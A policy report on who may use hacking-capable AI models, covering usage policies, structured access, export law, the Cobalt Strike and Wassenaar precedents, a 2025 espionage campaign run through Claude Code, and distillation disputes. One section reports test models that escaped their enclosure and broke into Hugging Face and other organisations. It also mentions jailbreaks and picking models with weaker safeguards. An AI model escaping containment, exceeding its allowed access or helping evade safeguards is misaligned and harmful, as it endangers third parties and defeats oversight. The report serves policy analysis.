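# Who gets to use AI that can hack: contracts, platform rules and law

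## What is being controlled, and with what tools

Contracts, technical checks and laws control who may use AI models that can hack, meaning models that can find flaws in software and write working attacks on them. These controls mainly concern frontier models, the most capable ones at any given time. In 2026 the companies that build and run these models made most of the decisions about access, above all the American competitors Anthropic and OpenAI. Governments acted mostly as customers and as partners in voluntary agreements, though the United States once issued an export order aimed at a single company.

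### One skill, two uses

A web shop's order form might accept a negative number of items, so that a customer who orders minus one coat is paid the price of a coat. The form then has a vulnerability, a flaw in software that an attacker could use. If the software's maker doesn't know about the flaw, it is a zero-day. The order for minus one coat is the exploit, the code or method that turns the flaw into an attack.

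Suppose two people ask an AI model to look through the shop's code for mistakes. One works for the shop and will add a line that rejects numbers below one. The other will order minus one thousand coats before anybody notices the mistake. The model does the same work for both and could give them identical answers. The shop's programmer may also want the exploit, because sending the bad order is the surest way to check that the repair works.

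An ability like this is called a dual-use capability. A model that refuses every question about hacking turns away the programmer as well as the thief. For that reason *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026), a paper partly funded by the UK AI Security Institute, rejects refusal by topic and proposes judging each request on several dimensions that bear on the balance between attack and defence. Even a careful reading of the request runs into what *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) calls the asymmetry problem: a person investigating a break-in and a person committing one can submit the same attack code, and a filter that examines only the code cannot tell them apart. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download, reported such a case after intruders got into its systems in July 2026. Commercial models blocked its analysis of the evidence,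 so its team switched to GLM 5.2, a model it could run on its own computers. One company's report doesn't show how often defenders meet this difficulty, but the difficulty is general, because code doesn't show whether the person submitting it has permission to use it.

### Hosted models, open weights and structured access

A trained model is a file of numbers, called parameters or weights. What the developer does with that file determines which controls remain possible.

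With a hosted model, the file stays on the computers of the developer or a cloud company. Customers send requests over the internet, usually through an API, the interface between their own software and the model. Every request passes through the host's machines, so the host can refuse or record it, limit how many requests a customer sends, or close the account. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the file, and anyone can download it, run it and retrain it. As OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* notes, the powers to monitor, moderate and withdraw access disappear on publication. The safeguards inside the model are also weak. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, users can get round them by fine-tuning (further training on new examples) or with a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past them. Jailbreaks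 work on hosted models too, but the host may notice and can fix the weakness for all users at once.

The law can still affect open weights. Most people would download them from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* points out that a US ban could apply to all of those companies. Offshore hosts and users would remain largely beyond its reach.

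*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and others, proposed building policy on hosting well before any model could hack competently. It described "central access licensing", under which users reach a capability in remote data centres, subject to terms and conditions, while the code stays private. Speed limits would hinder large-scale abuse, and an explicit ban on malicious use would give clear legal recourse. The paper left open how a provider could detect malicious use and how users could tell whether the provider itself was malicious.

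*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) developed the idea under its current name. Withholding part of the information works for facts, such as those in a medical record, but it works badly for know-how, because any amount that enables the good uses also enables the bad ones. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a chatbot prone to offensive answers, which Microsoft published without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users either couldn't use it at all or found a substitute for the missing code online and had full use of it. Shevlane instead proposes letting people use the tool without handing it over, much as a keycard opens some rooms of a building. The developer then needs to control who uses the model, for what and how often. It also needs to control copying and modification, since anyone who can copy the model can avoid the rules on use.

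One objection is that this concentrates power in developers, who also have a commercial interest. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the standards, and that publishing weights gives each user freedom but no say over what other users do. This reply requires someone outside the company to step in. If nobody does, the benefit to defenders depends on "a vendor's private allocation decisions", in the words of *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), a paper on a model that Anthropic had given only to chosen organisations. The paper favours a middle course in which providers verify and monitor defenders and serve many more of them.

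### The tools, from contract to statute

Every customer of a hosted model accepts the provider's terms of service, a contract that the provider writes. The usage policy is the part that lists what the provider forbids. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers anyone who sends input to its models, including people who reach them through a cloud company or inside another firm's product. It forbids finding or exploiting vulnerabilities without the system owner's authorisation, but allows security research on systems the user owns or has permission to test. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) also forbid breaching someone else's system. Both companies restrict distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. OpenAI says the copy can acquire the capabilities without the safeguards. The penalties are commercial: a warning, slower service, suspension or loss of the account. Under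 Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, a business customer must also defend Anthropic against third-party claims arising from forbidden use.

Providers enforce the contract with technical tools that they design themselves and apply to every request. A safety classifier, a smaller AI system, inspects requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Staff use logs to look for patterns over time. Identity checks, similar to banks' know-your-customer checks, allow vetted access, in which people and organisations whose identity and purpose the provider has checked can use a stronger or less restricted model. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program is one example. The heaviest sanction is a ban. *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives a total of 11.4 million accounts banned by Anthropic from January to June 2026, but this covers breaches of every sort, including use from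 unsupported countries, and does not show how many involved hacking. These tools make mistakes. Anthropic states that being blocked does not by itself indicate a violation, and OpenAI offers deactivated users an appeal form.

Research on training may lead to a more precise tool. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes models trained to keep knowledge of dual-use fields, including cybersecurity, separate from their other knowledge. A provider could then give some users access to that knowledge and withhold it from others. The largest of these models had 5 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models.

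A safety framework is a company's published policy on what it will do when a model reaches a given level of dangerous capability. It binds the developer instead of the customer. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) describes how this works at Google DeepMind. Staff set a capability threshold and test the model against it. If the model crosses the threshold, they add monitoring, restrict access to vetted groups and tighten security around the weights, and then a separate team tries to defeat those measures. Anthropic published the first version of its equivalent, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 (*Voluntary Commitments*, 2026). The company writes the policy, judges its own compliance and can change the rules, so a breach damages its reputation but has few other consequences, except where a legislature has turned such promises into law.

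Developers who publish weights can attach a licence. Some include behavioural-use clauses, which *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024) describes as conditions on how people use software or a model, rather than on how they copy it. The clauses bind people who download the weights and anyone they share them with. To enforce the clauses, the developer must find the offender without the help of logs and then go to court. The legal footing is also unsettled. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) reports no consensus on how open-source principles apply to weights.

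In a government procurement contract, the agency can demand features, access or freedom of use as a condition of buying, and the supplier can insist on its own limits. Anthropic reserves the right to tailor its restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal powers, and OpenAI requires customers to get its approval for national security uses. When the reseller Carahsoft offers Anthropic's models to public bodies, its terms still include Anthropic's usage policy. Either side can end the contract or claim what the other owes, but the government is also a very large customer that can buy elsewhere.

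Export control laws require a government licence before certain goods, software or technology go to foreign countries or people. In the United States, the Commerce Department writes the rules for dual-use items under powers from Congress. The rules also cover deemed exports, which are releases of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country. The department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an is-informed letter. Violators can face fines, prison and the loss of the right to export. These controls also put friendly countries at a considerable disadvantage. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) observes that allied defenders need the same hacking abilities that justify restriction. It urges developers to build schemes that preserve access for allied countries' national cyber security agencies, critical infrastructure operators and cyber incident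 response teams, even when general access is restricted.

An executive order is an instruction from the US president to federal agencies, and it binds private companies only where a statute already gives the president that power. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. It tells the director of the National Security Agency to determine which models count as covered frontier models, those whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model. The order expressly authorises no mandatory licence and creates no right that anyone could enforce in court, so a developer that does not take part breaks no rule. The Congressional Research Service, Congress's research staff,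 notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the scheme has gaps if major developers decline to join.

A statute is the only tool that can bind developers, customers and third parties alike. Regulators, prosecutors and courts enforce it, and those who break it can face fines or prison.

### What computer-crime law already covered

The main American statute against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which grew out of a 1984 law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime and the Law* (2023), many accounts trace the act to *WarGames*, a 1983 film in which a teenager gets into the computer that controls American nuclear weapons. Congress had intruders in mind, and the act's seven offences reflect that, including taking information through unauthorised access, computer fraud, knowingly damaging computers by sending them code, and extortion.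 A first offence carries up to one year in prison for trespassing in a government computer and up to five for computer fraud.

None of the seven offences covers owning or renting a capable tool. The nearest provision bans trafficking in passwords "or similar information" that opens a computer to unauthorised access. The Senate committee behind it meant those words to include longer explanations of how to get into other people's machines, so the provision might cover a seller of break-in instructions. But the seller must act knowingly and with intent to defraud, and the provision has seen little use. A search in December 2022 found only 33 reported federal cases that mentioned it. General criminal law also makes people liable for assisting or encouraging a crime, as an article at Just Security explains, but this too depends on their state of mind. A company that rents a general-purpose model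 to a customer whose plans it does not know is far from meeting either standard. In the web-shop example, the law can punish the thief once he has taken the coats, but it does not regulate his access to the model.

Cases where a model breaks in without being told to are harder. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried out the intrusion at Hugging Face. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), an alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr, recounts that OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability with safeguards reduced, inside an enclosure with a single link to the outside. The models found a flaw in that link, got out, and broke into Hugging Face two days later, carrying out about 17,000 actions. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and disclosed that its models had entered three organisations' systems because a misconfiguration had left test environments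 connected to the internet.

No court has decided how the act's intent requirements apply when software chose the target. Cohen and her co-authors see a plausible case under the provision on recklessly causing damage. They cite the 1991 appeal ruling that upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program spread across university and military computers without further direction from him. The provision's wording makes such a case harder to prove, because recklessness is enough for the damage but the access itself must still be intentional. A prosecutor would have to show that somebody at the company intended the access. Executive Order 14409 tells the Attorney General to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI for illegal access, but it does not change these requirements or create a new offence.

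### Questions for each case

Since criminal law leaves the matter of access open, somebody else has to settle it, and five questions bring out how.

- Who decides: a developer, a cloud company, an agency, a legislature, or whoever happens to download a file?
- On what authority? A company relies on ownership and contract, an agency on powers that a legislature gave it, and sometimes an official has only influence.
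- By what criteria? Identity, nationality, profession and stated purpose select very different people, and a classified threshold is one that outsiders cannot check.
- With what appeal? A form on a website, an arbitrator and a judge offer unequal chances of reversing a mistake.
- How easily can people evade the rule, whether with a jailbreak, a second account, a distilled copy or an open-weight model on a computer that no provider monitors?

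## Before AI: licensing and export rules for hacking tools

Some sellers and governments restricted access to hacking software long before AI models could write exploits. The seller of one popular tool vetted each buyer, and a group of governments agreed to require export licenses for a class of such software. Both controls had problems, for different reasons.

### Cobalt Strike and its pirated copies

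Many companies pay security professionals, called a red team, to attack their systems and test whether staff would notice a real intruder. Cobalt Strike is a commercial tool for this work. According to The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says* (2025), it dates from 2012, and the security firm Fortra bought it in 2020.

An attacker using Cobalt Strike gets someone to open a link or attachment that installs a small program called Beacon. Beacon connects to the attacker's command-and-control server, through which the attacker can explore the machine, copy files and install more software. A red team then writes a report for the client, while a criminal gang installs ransomware, which locks the victim's files until somebody pays. A test with an unrealistic tool is of little use, and Fortra says that Cobalt Strike "aspires to differ little from the advanced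 threat malware it emulates".

Fortra therefore tries to control who gets Cobalt Strike. Staff screen every order and trial request for signs of deception, check foreign ones against US government lists of prohibited parties, and assess whether the customer has a plausible use for the tool. Buyers must accept rules on ethical use. The trial version is worse at evading defences, and the full version puts a customer identifier in the files it generates. The US Commerce Department placed Cobalt Strike in an export category meant for encryption software, which limits the countries and customers Fortra may sell to. Fortra also reports every foreign sale and trial to the government.

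The original maker, Strategic Cyber, described refusing a trial request that appeared to come from a detective in a small-town police department. The department was real and its location raised no concern, so the request would have passed a check of identity alone, but the company couldn't see why a small police force would need the tool. A few days later it received an oddly worded follow-up from an account with the display name "Minolta Copier" and an email address that matched a model of office printer. The company concluded that the department had been hacked and phoned to warn it.

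The vetting worked on that occasion, but criminals didn't have to go through it. In *Identifying Cobalt Strike Servers*, the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future reports that somebody cracked the downloadable trial (removed its licence restrictions) and unauthorised copies then appeared on dark-web markets. Britain's National Crime Agency dates criminal use of pirated copies to the mid-2010s, and says the guides and training videos made for paying customers also helped criminals with little skill or money. MDSec, which sells a rival tool called Nighthawk, considers trials that customers run on their own machines one of the most likely ways for such a product to leak. It sells Nighthawk only in licences for three or more users, and relies on the price to deter everyone except established red teams.

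Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) linked ransomware families associated with cracked copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries. Some of these attacks delayed chemotherapy. Microsoft also found hackers acting in the interests of Russia, China, Vietnam and Iran using cracked copies.

On March 31, 2023, a federal court in New York granted Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a group that health organisations use to share threat information, an order against the servers behind these copies. The three did not know exactly who ran the servers. The order let them notify internet providers and national response teams, who could then take the servers offline. According to Axios' *Microsoft and cybersecurity firm Fortra go after top hacking tool* (2023), it also let them seize domain names used to store and share the malicious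 versions. Their claims included copyright infringement, because the criminals had altered Fortra's and Microsoft's code. Copyright law applied to the criminals even though they had never signed Fortra's contract and so were not bound by its vetting rules.

An American court's reach is limited, and a Fortra executive told Cybersecurity Dive that the seized domains were "generally under U.S. jurisdiction". But in the last week of June 2024, police in Operation Morpheus, led by the National Crime Agency, acted against 690 instances of malicious Cobalt Strike software at 129 internet providers in 27 countries. Providers and police had taken down 593 of them by the end of the week. The operation took more than two and a half years to prepare.

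### Did unauthorised use fall?

Fortra's *Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike* (March 2025) reported that unauthorised copies had fallen by 80% over two years. It said that Fortra and its partners had seized more than 200 domains, and that malicious servers now stayed online for less than a week after detection in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide. Fortra did not publish the counts behind the 80% figure, and it has an interest in reporting a large fall.

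Outside measurements also show a decline, but a slower one. Spamhaus, which tracks malicious servers and took part in the 2024 operation, counts the command-and-control servers associated with each tool. The table compares its counts for Cobalt Strike and Sliver, a free open-source tool for the same kind of work.

| Period | Cobalt Strike servers | Sliver servers |
|---|---|---|
| July–December 2023 | 5,628 | 800 |
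| January–June 2025 | 4,107 | 1,177 |
| July–December 2025 | 3,451 | 1,904 |
| January–June 2026 | 1,110 | 3,008 |

The 2023 figures are sums of the two quarterly counts in Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update*, the 2025 figures come from a later edition, and the 2026 figures come from Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update* (2026). On these counts, Cobalt Strike declined by only 27% between late 2023 and early 2025, and the fall didn't reach 80% until 2026. The two series don't measure quite the same thing, and Fortra's starts earlier, which may explain part of the gap. But Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) also found only a slight drop in Cobalt Strike detections in 2025. The tool still accounted for more than half of the servers linked to offensive security tools, which Recorded Future attributed partly to the long-standing availability of leaked source code.

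The Sliver column matters more for policy, because nobody vets Sliver's users and the tool is free, so criminals don't need to pirate it. Between the last two periods, Cobalt Strike lost 2,341 servers and Sliver gained 1,104. The total for the two tools therefore fell by 23%, compared with 68% for Cobalt Strike alone. Spamhaus doesn't say whether takedowns caused the change or criminals preferred another tool.

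### Intrusion software and the Wassenaar Arrangement

Governments controlled a category of software instead of one product. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states that have coordinated export controls on weapons and dual-use goods since 1996. The United States, Russia, Japan and most European countries are members, but China and Israel are not. Members agree on control lists by consensus, but the lists bind companies only once a government writes them into its own law, and each government makes its own licensing decisions.

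In December 2013, after Britain had proposed a control, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added entries on "intrusion software" to their export control list. The target was commercial spyware. Researchers had found FinFisher, a surveillance product of the Anglo-German company Gamma, in emails sent to Bahraini activists.

Under the definition, intrusion software is software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protections. It must also either extract or change data, or alter the normal path of a running program so that the program carries out instructions from outside. The members controlled the systems and software used to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the "technology" for developing it. In export law, technology means know-how, including written instructions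 and technical advice. The members did not control intrusion software itself, because that would have made a traveller with an infected phone an exporter.

The control on technology for developing intrusion software caused trouble because the definition of intrusion software covers a researcher's proof that a flaw is real as well as a criminal's exploit. Suppose a researcher in Texas finds a flaw in a Korean company's phone. To convince the manufacturer, she writes a program that gets past the phone's protections and opens the calculator. Her explanation of how she did it could count as controlled technology, and sending it to Korea would be an export.

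The Commerce Department published a draft rule to adopt the control in May 2015. It required a licence for every destination except Canada, allowed few of the usual exceptions, and made refusal the default for products with zero-day exploits or rootkits (software that hides an intruder's presence). It expressly covered penetration-testing products, which include Cobalt Strike.

The proposal drew nearly 300 comments, most of them critical. Google warned that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences. Large security teams include people of many nationalities, so a conversation about an exploit in a California office could count as a deemed export. A company under attack might also want to send a sample and an analysis to a colleague abroad within the hour, but a licence application can take weeks. The department answered that a report describing a flaw would need no licence,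 though know-how for building the exploit would. This did little to reassure researchers, because a useful report often contains both.

Some evidence supported this worry. Japan had already adopted the control, and in September 2015 HP withdrew its sponsorship of a Tokyo contest that awarded researchers prizes for demonstrating exploits against phones and passed the flaws to the manufacturers to fix. The organiser blamed the legal cost of complying.

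European Union countries, however, had applied the same text since the end of 2014 with much less disruption, which suggests that the American draft's strict licensing terms made things worse. The control also addressed a real trade in spyware. In July 2015, while the comment period was open, hackers published internal files of the Italian company Hacking Team, which showed sales to Sudan and other repressive governments. The next year, Italy withdrew the company's general export licence and made it apply separately for sales outside the EU. The control worked roughly as intended against a company that sold finished spyware to governments.

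The United States never put the 2015 draft into force. After 125 members of Congress objected, the Commerce Department announced in early 2016 that it would ask the other Wassenaar members to change the arrangement's text. It added security practitioners to its delegation, including Katie Moussouris, who had started Microsoft's programme of paying outsiders to report flaws. The talks that year achieved little, but in December 2017 the members agreed on a new version.

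The 2017 text exempts the exchange of technology for "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response". Both definitions require the information to go to people or organisations responsible for fixing the flaw or dealing with the incident. The members also narrowed the wording about operating and communicating with intrusion software to "command and control", and exempted ordinary software updates that the system's owner has authorised.

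The Commerce Department issued its own rule in October 2021, effective March 2022. The tools are on the American control list, but a new licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, lets most sales go ahead without an application. It does not cover embargoed countries or, with narrow exceptions, government customers in countries that the United States regards as a security concern. Sales to private customers in China and Russia generally need a licence too, although the exception covers some, such as those to banks and hospitals, and also covers vulnerability disclosure and incident response. Exporters may not use it if they know, or have reason to know, that the buyer will break into systems without permission. Whether a sale needs a licence now depends mostly on who is receiving the tool and why, which is similar to what Fortra asks its customers.

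The United States took eight years to turn the first Wassenaar text into a working rule. That rule largely doesn't cover tools like Sliver, because the Wassenaar lists exempt software in the public domain.

### Does any of this apply to a hosted model?

Cobalt Strike escaped Fortra's control because customers ran it on their own computers, so Fortra could not switch off a copy once somebody had cracked it. If the provider of a hosted AI model approves the wrong person, it can close the account without a court order or help from police in other countries. The provider can also notice misuse from the requests it receives, whereas Fortra's customer identifier is useful only after an investigator has found a file.

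Choosing whom to approve is no easier, though. The hacked police department would have passed an identity check at an AI company too, and a thief who takes over an approved customer's account gets that customer's access. Strategic Cyber caught the attempt because somebody asked why that customer wanted that product. Asking this is practical for the seller of a specialist tool, but much harder for a provider with millions of users. MDSec's rule of selling only to larger teams is easy to apply, but if AI companies adopted it, they would exclude small defenders, who may have the most to gain from an AI model that finds flaws.

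Hosting also protects only the hosted model. If intruders stole the weights, the owner would be in Fortra's position after its source code leaked. Even without a theft, a substitute that anyone can download would weaken the controls, as Sliver's growth suggests.

Export law is hard to apply to hosted software because the Commerce Department has generally treated letting a foreign customer run software on an American server as a service, not an export of that software. The department still used export powers against an AI company in 2026.

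The problem with definitions is almost the same for AI, except that the provider now writes them. A usage policy that forbids "exploit development", or a safety classifier trained to block it, can catch the researcher with the calculator just as the 2013 text did. The 2017 solution is hard to copy because it depends on who receives the information, and a provider usually can't see where an answer goes after it reaches the customer. Providers can correct a bad definition in days, while Wassenaar's members needed four years. But an AI company can also tighten a classifier without asking its customers, whereas the Commerce Department had to publish its draft and invite objections before the rule could affect anyone.

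## Terms of service: the rules every user accepts

Most customers of a hosted model can start sending requests as soon as they open an account and accept the terms, including the usage policy. Nobody reviews their order first, as Fortra's staff do for Cobalt Strike. The provider looks for misuse once they start using the model.

The rules change often. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* announced a separate section on breaking into computers and networks, which took effect on September 15, 2025. Anthropic's current policy dates from November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API usage policy*, which tracks changes to it. OpenAI's current policy took effect eight days later. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is older and much shorter than both.

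### Three policies and one security test

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Finding or exploiting flaws without the owner's permission; malware; denial-of-service attacks; unauthorised tools for breaking into many systems | Destroying, compromising or breaching another's system, including "malicious or abusive cyber activity" | Content that facilitates phishing, malware or disruption of anyone's services |
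| Allowed | Research and testing on the user's own systems, with the owner's permission, or under a bug bounty programme (which pays outsiders for reporting flaws) | Exceptions that OpenAI grants to particular partners, case by case | Exceptions that Google may make for education, science, documentary work, art or substantial public benefit |
| After a breach | Warning, slower or limited service, suspension, termination | Loss of access or other penalties | Notice, then limits on AI products or the whole Google account after repeated violations |

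Suppose a hospital hires a security tester to find out whether its staff would open a dangerous attachment. She asks a model for a convincing fake email and a small program that reports when somebody opens it.

Anthropic's policy comes closest to clearly permitting her work, because its section on computer systems exempts testing that the owner has authorised. But Anthropic also bans phishing and malware in a section on fraud, and the exemption doesn't cover that section, so a strict reader could still object. OpenAI has no general sentence about authorised testing. It bans breaching "another's" system and "malicious or abusive" activity. A test that the hospital ordered is presumably neither, but she has to infer that. Google bans content that facilitates phishing or malware and doesn't mention the owner's permission. She would need one of its exceptions, and the policy includes no procedure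 for requesting one.

Even the clearest of these rules depends on whether the hospital agreed, which the provider can't see. Outside the identity-checked tiers, the provider relies on the customer's word.

Providers monitor how customers use their services. Google's *Abuse monitoring* describes automated scanning of API requests, followed by manual checks of projects that repeatedly look suspicious. According to Google's enforcement page, *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, customers can appeal through a link in the notice they receive. OpenAI reserves the right to withhold access, even without establishing a breach, wherever it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users or anyone else. Both companies handle appeals against their own decisions.

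### Rules about countries and owners

Other rules depend on the customer's location. OpenAI's *Supported countries and territories* lists the places from which people may use its services, and anyone who connects from elsewhere risks having their account blocked or suspended. The list includes Afghanistan but not China.

A ban based only on location doesn't stop a Chinese company from signing up through an office in Singapore. On September 4, 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* extended the company's ban to firms controlled by owners in unsupported countries, wherever the firms operate. This includes any firm more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those countries. The rule also applies to Russian, Iranian and North Korean owners, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia,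 Iran and North Korea*, which described it as a first for a major American AI company. A Singapore start-up that is 60% owned by a Beijing company can't become a customer. If the stake is 40%, the answer is less clear, because the rule covers any form of control, and majority ownership is only one.

Anthropic argued that Chinese law can oblige companies to share data or help the intelligence services, regardless of what their managers want. It also argued that such companies could use Claude to improve their own AI and compete with American and allied firms. This second concern is commercial as well as strategic, since Anthropic is one of those firms. But Anthropic also expected the rule to cost it revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025).

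Chinese companies found ways around Anthropic's ban on their use of Claude. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Ant Financial, a Chinese financial company, had given employees corporate Claude accounts linked to its Singapore entity, and that ByteDance, which created TikTok, had reimbursed engineers for personal subscriptions. Other companies used Claude through cloud services such as Microsoft's Azure. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*, which summarises the investigation, notes that these practices reportedly broke neither American nor Chinese law. Because they broke only Anthropic's terms, it was up to Anthropic to police them.

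Anthropic's enforcement methods have drawbacks. The company looks for signs such as the time zone on a user's computer. The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem* describes reports of hidden code in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that could flag users in China or with links to a Chinese AI developer. An Anthropic employee called the code an experiment against account abuse. Alibaba responded by banning its staff from using the tool. Anthropic can also ask for a government identity document, but Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* reported in June 2026 that the policy didn't apply to business customers. An identity check could therefore catch a ByteDance engineer with a personal subscription but miss an Ant employee with a corporate account.

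A customer's country is also a poor guide to the customer's intentions. Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) examined 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could also have served harmful ends.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, about when the new section on computer intrusion took effect, Anthropic detected suspicious activity on its service. Its investigators concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using Claude Code to break into other organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports roughly thirty targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government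 agencies. The group got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, with people making perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign.

Over the next ten days Anthropic mapped the operation and banned accounts as it found them. It also notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Afterwards it expanded its detection systems and built better classifiers, and on November 13 it published a report on the operation.

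The usage policy forbade everything the group did, but it did not visibly deter them. A government's hackers have little to fear from a contract whose heaviest penalty is a closed account. The terms let Anthropic close the accounts immediately, but it did so only after some of the break-ins had succeeded, and the bans did not affect any other tools the group had.

Several outside experts were unimpressed by the report. In the University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, the computer scientist Toby Murray pointed out that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' computers, that let other organisations check whether the same people attacked them. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, made the same complaint to CyberScoop and said that the techniques were off-the-shelf.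 The day after publication, Anthropic also had to correct its claim that Claude made thousands of requests per second at the campaign's peak to thousands of requests, often several per second.

The missing indicators make it hard for outsiders to confirm that the campaign happened as Anthropic described it. The familiar techniques are a weaker objection, because Anthropic's main claim was that the people involved had to do very little. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and NYU, called the attacks trivial but said the AI largely directed them itself. Anthropic also reported that Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret, which limited its autonomy.

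Outsiders can check more of the September 2026 threat report. It lists indicators for some of its cases, and Microsoft had separately published a report on the method of theft used in one of them, a Russian-linked espionage operation. Anthropic's account of the 2025 campaign still has little independent confirmation.

### Distillation

A company can acquire a frontier model's abilities without stealing its weights, by sending the model a very large number of requests and training its own model to imitate the answers. Developers routinely distil their own models this way to make cheaper versions.

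Anthropic forbids training any AI model on Claude's outputs without permission. OpenAI forbids it only for models meant as alternatives to its own. Since November 2026, OpenAI has also barred customers from using its models to write training tasks for such a model, score that model's answers or select its training data, even if somebody else does the training. Google's usage policy doesn't mention distillation, but its *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* barred customers from using its services to develop machine-learning models as early as March 2023.

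In April 2026 the White House accused mostly China-based actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On September 8 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, named six companies in a joint advisory: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy, CyberScoop reports. They also judged the Chinese government was likely aware of it, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The advisory lists the models each company targeted, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

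Anthropic published its own figures in the same week. It accused five of the Chinese developers on the agencies' list, leaving out StepFun, and added Xiaomi and SenseTime. The table gives the number of exchanges (a request and its answer) that Anthropic attributed to five of these seven developers.

| Developer | Exchanges | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May–July |
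| Moonshot AI | over 23 million | May–July |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The totals cover different periods, so they are a poor basis for ranking the companies. DeepSeek's averages about 860,000 exchanges a day, and Moonshot's averages 250,000 if its traffic was spread over all three months. The similarity between Anthropic's list and the government's is only weak confirmation, because the agencies may well have relied partly on the American companies' records.

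The Zhipu case bears most directly on hacking. Anthropic says that before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, Zhipu set out to copy the cyber abilities of leading American models. It began with Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model. When Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, Zhipu's staff switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because they judged their safeguards weaker. But defenders also use GLM models, as Hugging Face did after its break-in.

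China's fullest official reply in this dispute came on July 27, before the advisory but after American officials had threatened sanctions. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), the Chinese Ministry of Commerce called the accusations baseless, said that many American companies had themselves distilled Chinese models, and cited large multinationals that regard distillation as a widely used technique. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) also calls distillation widely accepted in the industry.

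Nobody disagrees on that point, and Anthropic itself calls distillation a legitimate training method. The dispute is about extraction without permission, as Aaj News' *Chinese military used US AI models to train defence systems* notes. The ministry's answer doesn't address the alleged fake accounts and stolen payment cards. Its complaint that the accusations lack legal backing is stronger, at least where the only rule broken was an American company's contract.

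That contract is hard to enforce at every step. The provider first has to work out who the customer is. The Alibaba traffic, for example, came through two main pools of accounts with disguised identities. When Anthropic banned the first pool, of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to the second. Some of these accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so a single account could have several companies behind it. Anthropic may be confident in its attribution, but a court would want evidence tying a named company to a false name, and Anthropic would then have to get any judgment against a company in China enforced there.

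Sometimes the copier never accepted the terms. Anthropic says SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, and a buyer like that may have no contract with Anthropic to breach. A copyright claim like Fortra's is also less clearly available, because distillation copies a model's answers rather than its code.

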